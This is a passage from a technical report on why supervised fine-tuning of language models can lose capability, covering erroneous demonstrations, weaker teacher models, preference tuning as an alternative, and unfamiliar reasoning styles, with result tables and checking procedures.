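Fine-tuning on NuminaMath's solutions lowered all four scores for both models, while fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's answers to the same questions raised all four. The largest losses were in coding and instruction following, which the training data didn't cover.

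Some of these losses are more certain than others. The 14B model's coding score was below the base model's at every saved checkpoint. Its MATH-500 score varied between 73.0 and 77.5 over the last five checkpoints, so the exact size of that 3-point loss is uncertain. The GPQA-Diamond losses are also uncertain, because the benchmark has only 198 questions and the paper gives two different scores for each base model. Using the lower base scores reduces the 14B model's loss from 5.7 points to 3.4, and the 8B model's from 2.5 points to 0.3. The NuminaMath models recovered little or not at all as training continued, so the losses were not just an early dip.

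Part of the 8B model's coding loss may come from the model failing to end its answers. During training, its answers to mathematics problems shrank on average from 907 tokens to 564, as one would expect from short demonstrations, but its answers to coding problems grew from about 1,500 tokens to 13,800. If most coding answers were still short, about two in five must have reached the 32,768-token limit and been cut off. The 14B model's coding answers averaged only 2,800 tokens, so most of its 17-point loss needs another explanation.

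The experiment can't show that errors in NuminaMath caused the loss of capability, because the Qwen3-32B answers differed from NuminaMath's solutions in three ways at once. Their final results had been confirmed, their steps were fuller, and they came from the same model family as the students. Ren and colleagues also give no error rate for the NuminaMath solutions.

The Qwen models' shared family doesn't fully explain the results. After training on NuminaMath, InternLM2.5-20B-Base, from a different developer, also fell from 53.7 to 45.7 on MATH-500, from 17.6 to 3.9 on LiveCodeBench and from 51.1 to 39.1 on IFEval, although it rose from 20.9 to 29.3 on GPQA-Diamond. Training on Qwen3-32B's plain solutions raised all four of InternLM's scores. When DeepSeek-R1, another developer's model, wrote the reasoning and answers, the Qwen 14B model improved about as much as it had with Qwen3-32B's.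 But a language model may be more familiar with text from any other model than with a mathematician's shorthand, so these results don't rule out familiarity as the cause.

The two Qwen3-32B versions give a cleaner comparison because they come from the same model and have the same final solutions. Without the chain of thought, the 14B model gained 13 fewer points on MATH-500 and 15 fewer on LiveCodeBench, but it still improved on both. Gaps in the written solution could do more harm than a missing chain of thought, but testing this would require filling the gaps in NuminaMath's solutions and changing nothing else.

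### How many wrong answers a model tolerates

Experiments that add errors on purpose can separate the effect of those errors from other effects. Li and Sen, in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the demonstrations for three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, answering a question from a passage, and translating English into French. They replaced the answer with a wrong one, or added either typing or grammatical errors to the question or source text. The table gives their results at 40% corruption for two of the models. Each task has its own measure, and higher scores are better.

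| Task and model | Starting model | Clean data | Wrong answers | Typing errors | Grammar errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, Qwen2-0.5B | 70.0 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2-7B | 1.1 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, Qwen2-0.5B | 41.0 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2-7B | 20.0 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, Qwen2-0.5B | 18.3 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
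| Translation, Llama-2-7B | 16.6 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong answers did the most harm by far. Typing and grammar errors changed these scores by less than three points and sometimes raised them slightly, perhaps because varied input makes a model more robust. The published version of the study covers five models and four tasks and reaches the same general conclusion. However, the typing and grammar errors were only in the input, which the model isn't trained to reproduce, so the study doesn't show that badly written answers are harmless.

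The review task also shows a limit of the voting argument. Li and Sen always took the model's most likely output, and even at 40% corruption the right label was still in the majority, but Qwen2-0.5B's accuracy fell to 57.7%. A likely reason is that the model never sees the votes for a new review and has to estimate them from similar ones. When the true split is 60 to 40, a small error in that estimate is enough to change the answer. In translation, the wrong answers were unrelated sentences with nothing in common, and replacing 40% of the data with them lowered these two models' scores by only about two points. That result fits the voting argument well, but the question-answering result fits it less well, because the wrong answers there were also random and the scores fell by 12 to 18 points.

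Most of these falls are not degradation in this report's sense, because the models still improved, only less than they would have with clean data. Of the three models in the first version of the study, which included the much older GPT-2, only Qwen2-0.5B ended below its starting score when 40% of the answers were wrong, and only on reviews. A model that already does the task well has less room to improve and can lose more of its existing ability.

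In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned one such model, OpenAI's August 2024 instruct version of GPT-4o. Each run used 6,000 demonstrations that mixed correct and wrong answers in code, finance, health and law. Another language model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 questions per subject. The table shows how many answers per hundred it rated poor or dangerous when the errors in the training data were obvious.

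| Wrong training answers | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

The damage from incorrect training data was clear when it made up 50% of the data and severe at 75%. The results section and table show insignificant effects at 10% to 25%, contrary to the abstract's claim that these levels dramatically degrade performance. Subtle errors did less harm than obvious ones at most levels. In law, when 75% of the data was incorrect, subtle errors led to 10 poor or dangerous answers, compared with 41 for obvious errors.

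The number of finance answers rated excellent did fall sharply, from 89 to 16, even with 10% wrong answers in the training data. Most of the others were rated good instead. Wrong answers are probably not the reason, because the number was about the same when they made up 25% of the data (14) or 50% (17). Fine-tuning on shorter or plainer answers could have the same effect. Ouyang and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model on entirely correct data, so the drop can't be attributed to wrong answers. The point that their graphs label 100% correct is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning.

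At the highest error levels, the harm spread beyond the subject of training. After training on legal answers of which 90% were wrong, GPT-4o gave harmful responses to between 30% and 47% of unrelated questions. When 50% or fewer of the training answers were wrong, the rate was zero in all the subjects tested.

### Solutions with wrong final answers can still teach

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found a less simple pattern than the results so far, which suggest that removing demonstrations with wrong answers should always help. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT, an instruct model, solve each training problem 64 times, then picked one solution with a right final answer and one with a wrong one. They fine-tuned base models on each set and compared the results with training on human solutions. There are no human solutions for Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver uses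 basic arithmetic to make a target number from a few given numbers. The starting scores below are without and with four solved examples in the prompt.

| Starting model and test | Starting score | Human solutions | Wrong final answers | Right final answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH-500 | 12 / 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 9 / 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 4 / 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
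| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 0 / 16 | – | 21 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 53 / 35 | 56 | 53 | 52 |

On GSM8K, training on solutions that all ended in a wrong answer improved the models as much as training on correct ones, and far more than training on human solutions. The 2-point advantage over human solutions on MATH-500 is only ten problems. The scores for all trained models are somewhat inflated because they are the best each run reached on the test.

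The first of two explanations Chandra and colleagues offer is that many of the wrong solutions are mostly right. They read ten of Gemma's wrong solutions and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten solutions with correct final answers and found flawed reasoning in four. In one of those four, which asked for the number of ways to choose four courses, the model counted the same case three times and happened to reach the correct total of nine. Its wrong solution to the same problem set up the right cases but made an arithmetic error.

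The second explanation is that text from a related model is easier to learn from. When Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrased the human solutions without changing their content, the 2B model's score rose from 17 to 20 and Gemma-2-9B's rose from 30 to 37. Some of that gain may come from format, though. In the paper's printed example, the paraphrase ends with a standard sentence stating the final answer, and the human solution has no such sentence.

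Another experiment separates correctness from familiarity better than the NuminaMath comparison does. Chandra and colleagues asked the same Gemma teacher for deliberately nonsensical solutions, such as one that multiplies the number of lemons per gallon of lemonade by the square root of 24. They mixed these with solutions that had right final answers and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixtures. With 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% nonsense, the model scored 23, 18, 14, 12 and 8 on MATH-500. The last score is below the 12 it had before training. The initial loss was between 0.55 and 0.59 for all five mixtures, compared with 0.86 for human solutions, so the mixtures were about equally familiar to the model and the errors must have caused the decline.

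These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they use "wrong" to mean different things. In the review task, the answer is a single label, so a wrong label makes the whole demonstration wrong. A ten-step solution with a mistake only in the last step still has nine correct steps, and the loss counts every token. Chandra and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer, who found that models tolerate many isolated miscalculations but are very sensitive to errors that corrupt all the later steps. On Countdown, where few answers can be partly right, correct solutions scored nearly twice as high as wrong ones.

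The starting model accounts for much of the remaining difference. Gemma-2-2B started at 12% on MATH-500 and could learn from flawed solutions, while Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 53% and gained almost nothing from any dataset, even those with correct solutions. A rule such as "up to 25% errors is safe" therefore doesn't carry over from one model or task to another.

### Sampling and verifying the answers

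The check starts with a random sample of about 200 demonstrations, taken from the final training data after any filtering and formatting. If the dataset combines several sources, each needs its own sample, because a good overall average can hide one bad source.

A program can compare final results and run code. For other answers, a strong current model can solve the question without seeing the dataset's answer, and a person can settle any disagreements between the two. Agreement with the dataset's answer key is weak evidence that an answer is correct, since the key may contain the error. Someone should also read the working in at least 50 of the demonstrations and mark steps that are false or don't follow from earlier ones, because any check of the final result would miss flawed solutions with right answers, like those in *Shape of Thought*.

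If 30 of 200 answers are wrong, the estimated error rate is 15%, with a 95% range of roughly 10% to 20%. If none are wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. An automatic checker makes mistakes of its own, and a hand-checked sample shows how many. Suppose it flags 20% of the demonstrations, catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The error rate is then:

(0.20 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 17.6%

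The error rate in the training data is hard to interpret without the starting model's error rate on the same questions. If 15% of the training answers are wrong, fine-tuning on them could still improve a model that gets 60% of the questions wrong, but it could make a model that gets only 5% wrong less accurate.

The next step is to check whether the errors follow a pattern. Sorting the wrong answers by source, topic and type of mistake will usually show this. Thirty unrelated mistakes are less worrying than twenty solutions that all omit the same case or drop a minus sign in the same place. If there is a pattern, searching the full dataset will show how common it is. It also helps to search for near-identical questions with different answers, because at least one of the answers is usually wrong.

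The model's own answers can help find suspicious demonstrations. If the starting model gives the same answer to a question nearly every time and the dataset has a different one, one of them is probably wrong. Retesting the model on the training questions after fine-tuning can find more, because some it will still get wrong. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, turned demonstrations into multiple-choice questions and tested fine-tuned models on each one several times. Across ten datasets, the models had failed to learn about 15% of the demonstrations. Some of these contradicted the model's existing knowledge or other demonstrations, but others were just rare or difficult, so a model's failure to learn a demonstration is a reason to check the answer, not proof that it is wrong.

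The wrong answers that the model did learn matter more. Asking it reworded versions of those questions will show whether the mistake has generalized. To test whether the errors caused a loss of capability, a developer can train two copies of the starting model on the same questions with the same settings, one with the original answers and one with the wrong answers corrected with as few changes as possible. If both copies lose about the same amount, something else caused the loss.

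## Checking whether the answers come from a weaker teacher

A dataset can make a model worse even after someone has corrected every wrong answer in it. SFT trains a model to write as its teacher does, so a model can lose more than it gains from a less able teacher. Reading the demonstrations one at a time may not reveal this, because a correct answer looks acceptable even when it explains less than the model would have or meets only four of a prompt's five requirements. After training on thousands of such answers, the model gives similar ones.

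### Imitating weaker models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this by removing from UltraFeedback all responses by models rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. This excluded GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and WizardLM-70B. The highest-rated remaining model was Vicuna-33B, at 1091, and others included Alpaca-7B and the Llama 2 chat models. The starting models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (1103) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (1176), were rated higher than all of these.

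For each prompt, Geng and colleagues paired the response that GPT-4 had graded highest with one it had graded lower. They ran SFT on the better responses alone and, separately, preference tuning, which trains a model to favor the better response over the worse one. The table shows five of their eight tests and the average of all eight. In AlpacaEval 2, another language model judges the answers.

| Model | MMLU | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | HumanEval+ | Average |
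| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 62.9 | 39.6 | 18.7 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 57.8 |
| after SFT | 61.8 | 34.3 | 12.3 | 68.0 | 75.4 | 54.0 |
| after preference tuning | 64.0 | 42.2 | 22.4 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 71.8 | 43.0 | 24.9 | 78.2 | 81.6 | 63.9 |
| after SFT | 65.7 | 34.6 | 8.9 | 59.9 | 80.8 | 56.1 |
| after preference tuning | 72.0 | 43.9 | 26.3 | 81.1 | 80.4 | 64.5 |

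SFT lowered the 8B model's average score by 7.8 points. More than half of that drop came from AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, which test instruction following, while coding hardly changed. The 3B model, whose rating was closer to its teachers', lost about half as much. The gains from preference tuning were small, and the 8B model's 0.6 points could be noise. The main result is that the same weak answers did no overall harm when the models learned from the comparison.

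Geng and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT, so one bad setting is unlikely to explain the loss of capability. However, all their learning rates for preference tuning were lower, and that alone would have changed the models less.

### An example with bold sections

A second experiment replaces "quality" with a countable feature, the number of sections with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes 5.9 of these sections on average when asked to include them. Geng and colleagues had the same model write answers with exact numbers of sections, then trained it on those answers.

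| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| Preferring 3 sections over 2 | 81.1 |
| Preferring 2 sections over 3 | 1.1 |
| Preferring one answer with 3 over another with 3 | 6.1 |

An answer with three sections is fine, but it has fewer than the model would normally write, and SFT on such answers lowered the model's section count. The model wrote all the answers itself, so an unfamiliar author can't explain the drop. When the model learned to prefer three sections over two, it wrote far more sections than any answer in its training data had.

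By this measure, 81.1 is an excellent result, but the tuned model put nearly every word in bold. It had learned from the pairs which direction was better, but not how far to go in that direction.

### Why the difference between two weak answers is informative

The preference-tuning method in these experiments is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a prompt x with a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, the loss is

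L = −ln σ( β [ ln(P(c | x) / P₀(c | x)) − ln(P(r | x) / P₀(r | x)) ] )

Here P is the model in training, P₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start, P and P₀ are equal, so the term in brackets is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the term in brackets rises to 1.386 and, with β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

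SFT pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen answer. DPO also pushes down every token in the rejected answer, so whatever the two have in common largely cancels. If they begin with the same words, those words cancel exactly in the formula above. (Geng and colleagues divide each log probability by the answer's length, which makes the cancellation approximate.)

One of their training pairs shows what a student model can learn from the difference between two answers. The question asks how many cupcakes are left when a pupil brings 30 for a class of 27 students, a teacher and an aide, and three students are absent. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct both worked out that there were 30 cupcakes and 24 students present. The larger model then added the two adults and correctly answered four, while the smaller model left them out and answered six. SFT on the better answer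 would also train the student model to copy the 3B model's wording, length and habits. With the pair, much more of the training signal concerns the two adults. Neither answer alone shows that including them made one answer better than the other.

The training loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' likelihoods, so it can fall even while both answers become less likely. Geng and colleagues saw this happen when they paired answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. The student got worse even though both answers were much better than its own. They suspect that training made good behavior less likely along with bad.

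### A teacher of equal ability

In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was its own teacher. It answered 50,000 prompts greedily, always choosing the most likely next token. SFT on these answers lowered its average from 63.9 to 62.7. The largest loss was 3.6 points on HumanEval+, or about six problems. Geng and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to these answers and lost some broader ability. Greedy answers lack the variety of the model's normal output, so the 1.2-point average loss doesn't show that training on ordinary on-policy samples does harm.

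Preferring its own answers to those of the 3B model raised the average slightly, to 64.3. Reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2.

Geng and colleagues then varied the teacher. Their student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an instruct model whose only post-training was SFT, and the teachers were Qwen2.5 instruct models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. SFT helped only when the teacher's average score was higher than the student's, and stronger teachers gave larger gains. Preference tuning also worked with weaker teachers. The 1.5B model scores 66.2 on GSM8K and the student 76.0, but training the student to prefer the 1.5B model's answers to a 0.5B model's raised its score to 79.8. Training the student to prefer the 3B model's answers to the 1.5B model's raised its average on eleven tests from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's own preference data, which uses much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, gave 63.0.

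The preferred responses have to be better than the rejected ones on every skill that matters. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is easier than the 1.5B model to trick into answering harmful requests. After training on the pairs that gave 63.4, the student's average on six safety tests fell from 93.2 to 85.5. Tülu 3's own data also lowered it, to 87.3, so the prompts may have caused part of the drop.

### The proof for a simple classifier

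Geng and colleagues prove that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student in logistic regression, where a model is a direction in d-dimensional space. Inputs are random points from a normal distribution. The correct label, yes or no, depends on which side of a flat boundary a point lies, and the boundary is perpendicular to a true direction θ*. A model's error rate is its angle from θ* divided by 180°, so a student at 36° is right 80% of the time, and teachers at 54° and 72° are right 70% and 60% of the time.

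The student trains on a simplified loss that raises the log probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing. Averaged over all inputs, training moves the student along v = θ_c − θ_r, the better teacher's direction minus the worse one's, with both scaled to length one. The part of v that points along θ* is

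cos 54° − cos 72° = 0.588 − 0.309 = 0.279

This is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, however poor both are. The rest of v is error, which does harm if it adds to the student's own mistakes. Writing α for each model's cosine with θ*, the student improves if

κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ ⟨e₀, e_v⟩ > 0

where e₀ and e_v are the parts of the student's direction and of v that are perpendicular to θ*. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the last term is usually close to zero. In this example, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs improve the student. SFT on the better teacher's labels, with enough data and training, would instead turn the student into a copy of that teacher, right 70% of the time.

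The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If the errors of all three models are unrelated, the same geometry gives the student a best possible accuracy of 80.2%, and training for too long lowers its accuracy towards 57%. If the two teachers err in the same direction, most of their error cancels and the student can reach 87.4%. This may be one reason why pairing two sizes of the same model family works.

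The proof assumes linear models, a true boundary that a linear model can fit perfectly, and training that stops in time. It also assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. This is the most doubtful assumption for language models, because they learn from much of the same text. If the better teacher shares the student's mistakes and the worse one doesn't, preferring the better teacher can reinforce those mistakes.

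### A replication on search tasks

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* repeated the comparison in June 2026 with questions that a model answers by searching Wikipedia over several turns. Both starting models were instruct models. Qwen3-4B was the better teacher, and Qwen3-1.7B wrote the rejected answers. Scores are F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, averaged over seven question sets.

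| Starting model | Before training | SFT on the 4B model's answers | Preference tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.7 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| Tülu3-8B | 48.7 | 43.8 | 51.3 |

Both methods used the same learning rate, which removes one doubt about the UltraFeedback result. But the preference method was ORPO, because DPO had reduced the share of correctly formatted answers from 97% to 83%. ORPO includes an SFT term on the chosen answers, so both methods train the model to imitate the 4B model. Adding the comparison with the 1.7B model turned a loss into a gain.

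The teacher's weakness may not fully explain the SFT losses. On the four sets that need several searches per question, the teacher, Qwen3-4B, averages 44.2, while Tülu3-8B fell from 48.0 to 42.8, slightly below the teacher. Over all seven sets, Qwen3-8B, which is from the teacher's family, lost less than half as much as Tülu3-8B. The teacher's style may have been less familiar to Tülu3-8B, which could explain some of that difference.

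Preference pairs don't always help either. Qwen3-8B's score on one question set fell by 1.3 points after it was trained on pairs of answers from ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to search with a simulated search engine, even though the 7B version wrote the chosen answers and the 3B version wrote the rejected ones.

### Students that outperform their teachers

An earlier line of research seems to contradict these SFT results. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models to stand in for the people. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger base model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. For comparison they fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels, which gave its ceiling. Their measure is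 the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The student beat its teacher in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, it recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and often more than 50% when the student was one of the largest models. It recovered roughly 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. On chess puzzles, it recovered almost nothing with the weakest teachers and over 40% when teacher and student were close in size.

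The students fell short of their ceilings partly because they copied their teachers' mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker, accuracy often rose at first and then dropped before the student had seen all the data once. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between teacher and student was widest. The term didn't help in every setting. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), later studies still find a gap between students with weak teachers and models trained on correct labels.

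### How both findings can be true

PGR compares the student with its teacher and its ceiling, while degradation compares it with its own starting score, so a model can do well on PGR and still degrade. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, for example, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that scores 60.2 on MATH-500, on solutions from two smaller models that had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step.

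| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student after SFT on all solutions | Student after SFT on correct solutions only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.0 | 71.2 | 79.0 |

After training on the 0.5B teacher's unfiltered solutions, the student scored 20 points above its teacher but 8 points below its own starting score. Yuan and colleagues use a version of PGR whose ceiling is the same student's score after reinforcement learning, 80.2. By that measure, the student recovered 41% of the gap between its teacher and the ceiling.

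The 1.5B teacher was also slightly weaker than the student, but its solutions raised the student's score by 11 points. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's well-organized, step-by-step reasoning, which the base model didn't yet do reliably. The Llama instruct models already had the habits that a weak teacher could have taught them, so they had little to gain and could lose ability. A base model's low starting score can also be partly due to the prompt. Burns and colleagues' students were base models too, and most sizes did poorly on the tasks before fine-tuning.

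The kind of answer also matters. SFT trains the student to reproduce every token of a written answer, which has hundreds of them, while a yes-or-no label shows the student which task to do and contains no style to copy. The amount of training matters too. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a study of small networks of a type used for images, the student could reach near-zero test error while still disagreeing with some of its teacher's labels. When training continued until it matched them all, its error rose to about the teacher's. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and adds that the teacher has to generalize well.

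A weak teacher is therefore most useful to a base model that has the knowledge for a task but doesn't yet use it. SFT on that teacher's full answers is unlikely to help an instruct model that already does the task better than the teacher does.

### Scoring the teacher before training

The check is to run the teacher and the starting model on the same tests before any training, with the fair conditions described earlier. The comparison should be made skill by skill, because averages can mislead. Here are the scores of Tülu-3-8B-SFT and one of its teachers from Geng and colleagues' experiments:

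| Test | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 31.2 | 63.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 79.8 | 87.4 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 64.0 |
| PopQA (facts about lesser-known subjects) | 29.6 | 15.7 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 61.2 | 31.5 |
| Average of eleven tests | 57.2 | 57.5 |

The smaller model is much better at mathematics, although the two models have similar average scores, so its mathematics answers might be worth imitating. SFT on its answers to questions about a passage would probably harm the larger model.

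Many open datasets mix answers from several teachers, so each teacher needs a separate score. Older teachers need particular scrutiny. By March 2025, GPT-3.5-Turbo's Arena rating of 1106 was about the same as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's, so answers from GPT-3.5-class models may be too weak even for fine-tuning a small instruct model.

When the teacher is a person or a model that is no longer available, the starting model can answer about 200 of the dataset's prompts, and a grader can compare its answers with the demonstrations without knowing which is which. A language model used as the grader should see each pair in both orders, and the answers' lengths should be checked because such graders tend to favor longer answers. If only the demonstration is right on 12 prompts and only the starting model is right on 31, a one-sided McNemar test gives p ≈ 0.003, strong evidence that the demonstrations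 are less accurate than the model's answers.

This comparison is also worth making when the teacher is available but someone has filtered its answers. Yuan and colleagues' 0.5B teacher would fail a test of general ability, yet training on its correct solutions raised the student's score by 9 points.

If the model has already lost ability, the questions it answered correctly before fine-tuning but now gets wrong can show whether it has been copying the teacher. Giving the teacher's specific wrong answer is stronger evidence of copying than just missing the same question, since many models get hard questions wrong. If few of the wrong answers match, the loss may have another cause, because even a stronger teacher can cause losses when its way of reasoning is unfamiliar to the model.

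## Checking whether the model was pushed into an unfamiliar style of reasoning

In May 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen instruct models on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to ordinary chat requests from Alpaca. The Qwen models got worse at hard mathematics. Both teachers were stronger than the Qwen models, so a weaker teacher can't explain the loss, and models this strong are unlikely to make many errors on simple requests. The researchers tentatively concluded that the training had pushed the Qwen models into a style of reasoning they weren't good at using.

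### Large losses on long problems, small ones elsewhere

The students included Qwen3 instruct models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with its reasoning mode off. The weakest teachers included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the main experiments the researchers used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. They then tested each student on 200 problems each from MMLU, IFEval, MATH-500 and a set of Olympiad problems.

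MMLU and IFEval scores mostly stayed near their starting values. Some students did much worse on MATH-500 and the Olympiad problems, though the loss varied a lot between pairs of teacher and student. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder problems. Students answered each MMLU question here with a single token, while the mathematics tests needed long chains of steps, so the loss seems to depend on how much reasoning a problem requires. Removing Alpaca's simple mathematics examples from the training data made no difference.

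If fine-tuning changes the result on 20% of the problems in a 200-problem test, the 95% range around the measured loss is about 6 points either way. That is precise enough to show a large loss, but not a gap of a few points between two teachers.

### Weak teachers, surprising text and noisy weights

The researchers tested three other explanations, one of which was that the student imitates a less able teacher. Chat answers contain few hard problems, but a student might still infer the teacher's ability from them. When the researchers plotted each student's loss of capability against the difference in ability, the fitted line reached zero loss only where the teacher outscored the student by about 13 points, so it predicts a substantial loss when the two are equally able.

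That line is weak evidence because it depends mostly on the Llama models, which are poor at mathematics and whose answers tend to harm other models trained on them. Without them, the correlation between the ability gap and the loss drops to 0.389, so the gap explains only about 15% of the variation in the loss. Llama's answers also differ from Qwen's in style, so the plot can't separate the effects of weakness and unfamiliarity. The losses caused by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are better evidence against this explanation, although weak teachers may well do additional harm.

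Surprising text might also cause the loss of capability by moving the weights erratically. However, the perplexity of the teacher's answers was only weakly related to the loss of capability. The researchers also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less harm. High perplexity alone is therefore not enough to cause the loss. It could still matter for ordinary prose, because much of a number list's perplexity comes from digits that no amount of training would make predictable.

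The remaining alternative was that SFT adds noise to the weights, which should make a model worse at everything. To test this, the researchers trained each student on an equal mix of its own earlier answers, with "mode A" in the system prompt, and the teacher's answers, with "mode B". The student did worse at mathematics in mode B but kept its ability in mode A. The same weights produced both results, so the training can't have damaged the ability in every context. However, the student's own answers may have protected its ability in mode A, so the experiment doesn't show that training on the teacher's answers alone would have left that ability intact.

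### Evidence for an unfamiliar style

The researchers use "reasoning style" to mean a model's habits when it solves a problem, such as its phrases, the order of its steps, how it splits a problem up and when it checks its work. Qwen models, for example, use mathematical typesetting and markdown even in many chat answers, but they stopped doing so after training on Llama's answers. Each model had learned to reason in its own style through reinforcement learning, so it had little practice in any other.

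In one prefilling test, the researchers gave a Qwen model trained on Llama's answers the opening of a solution that Qwen had written before that training, and let it continue. Its accuracy improved much faster than that of Llama models given Qwen openings. The comparison with Llama is needed because an opening contains part of the solution, which would help any model. It is an imperfect control, since a model that is worse at mathematics may also be worse at finishing a correct solution that another model started.

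In another experiment, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which can answer with or without a separate chain of thought, were trained on the teacher's answers with reasoning off. Their chains of thought were therefore never trained to resemble the teacher's. Both models kept their ability when tested with reasoning on.

The researchers also tried putting examples of the teacher's style in the system prompt during training and removing them for the test. This was meant to keep the model from adopting the style permanently, since the prompt would already call for it. Ten Alpaca prompts with Llama's answers reduced the capability loss for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, but helped Llama-70B and Qwen3-4B less. Ten prompts with Qwen's answers never prevented the loss.

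A change in surface style does little harm by itself. Models trained on their own answers, written under an instruction to talk like a pirate, lost little or nothing except on IFEval, which directly penalizes some features of pirate speech. These answers were off-policy, because the models wouldn't normally write that way, but not off-model, because no other model had written them. "Style" in this explanation therefore has to mean how the model works through a problem, which none of the experiments measured directly. Formatting is only a rough sign of it.

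The researchers call each piece of evidence weak, and several of the effects differ between models. Together, the evidence makes a good case for Qwen students and a less certain one for other students.

### The same content from different writers

A fairer test would keep the content of the training answers fixed and change only who writes them. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) came close to this in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They took two sets of chat answers from GPT-4.1, had different models rewrite them with fuller explanations, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on each version. The table gives GPQA accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

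| Who rewrote the answers | First set | Second set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B, the student | 67.2 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 to 60.4 | 57.1 to 60.4 |

Before training, the student model scored between 72.7 and 74.2. Training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 5 lowered its score by 12 to 17 points, while training on rewrites by either Qwen model lowered it by 3 to 7. Rewrites by a larger model from the student's own family did no more harm than the student's own rewrites, so the teacher's ability didn't determine the size of the loss. The score still fell somewhat when the student trained on its own rewrites, and an unfamiliar writer can't explain that part of the loss.

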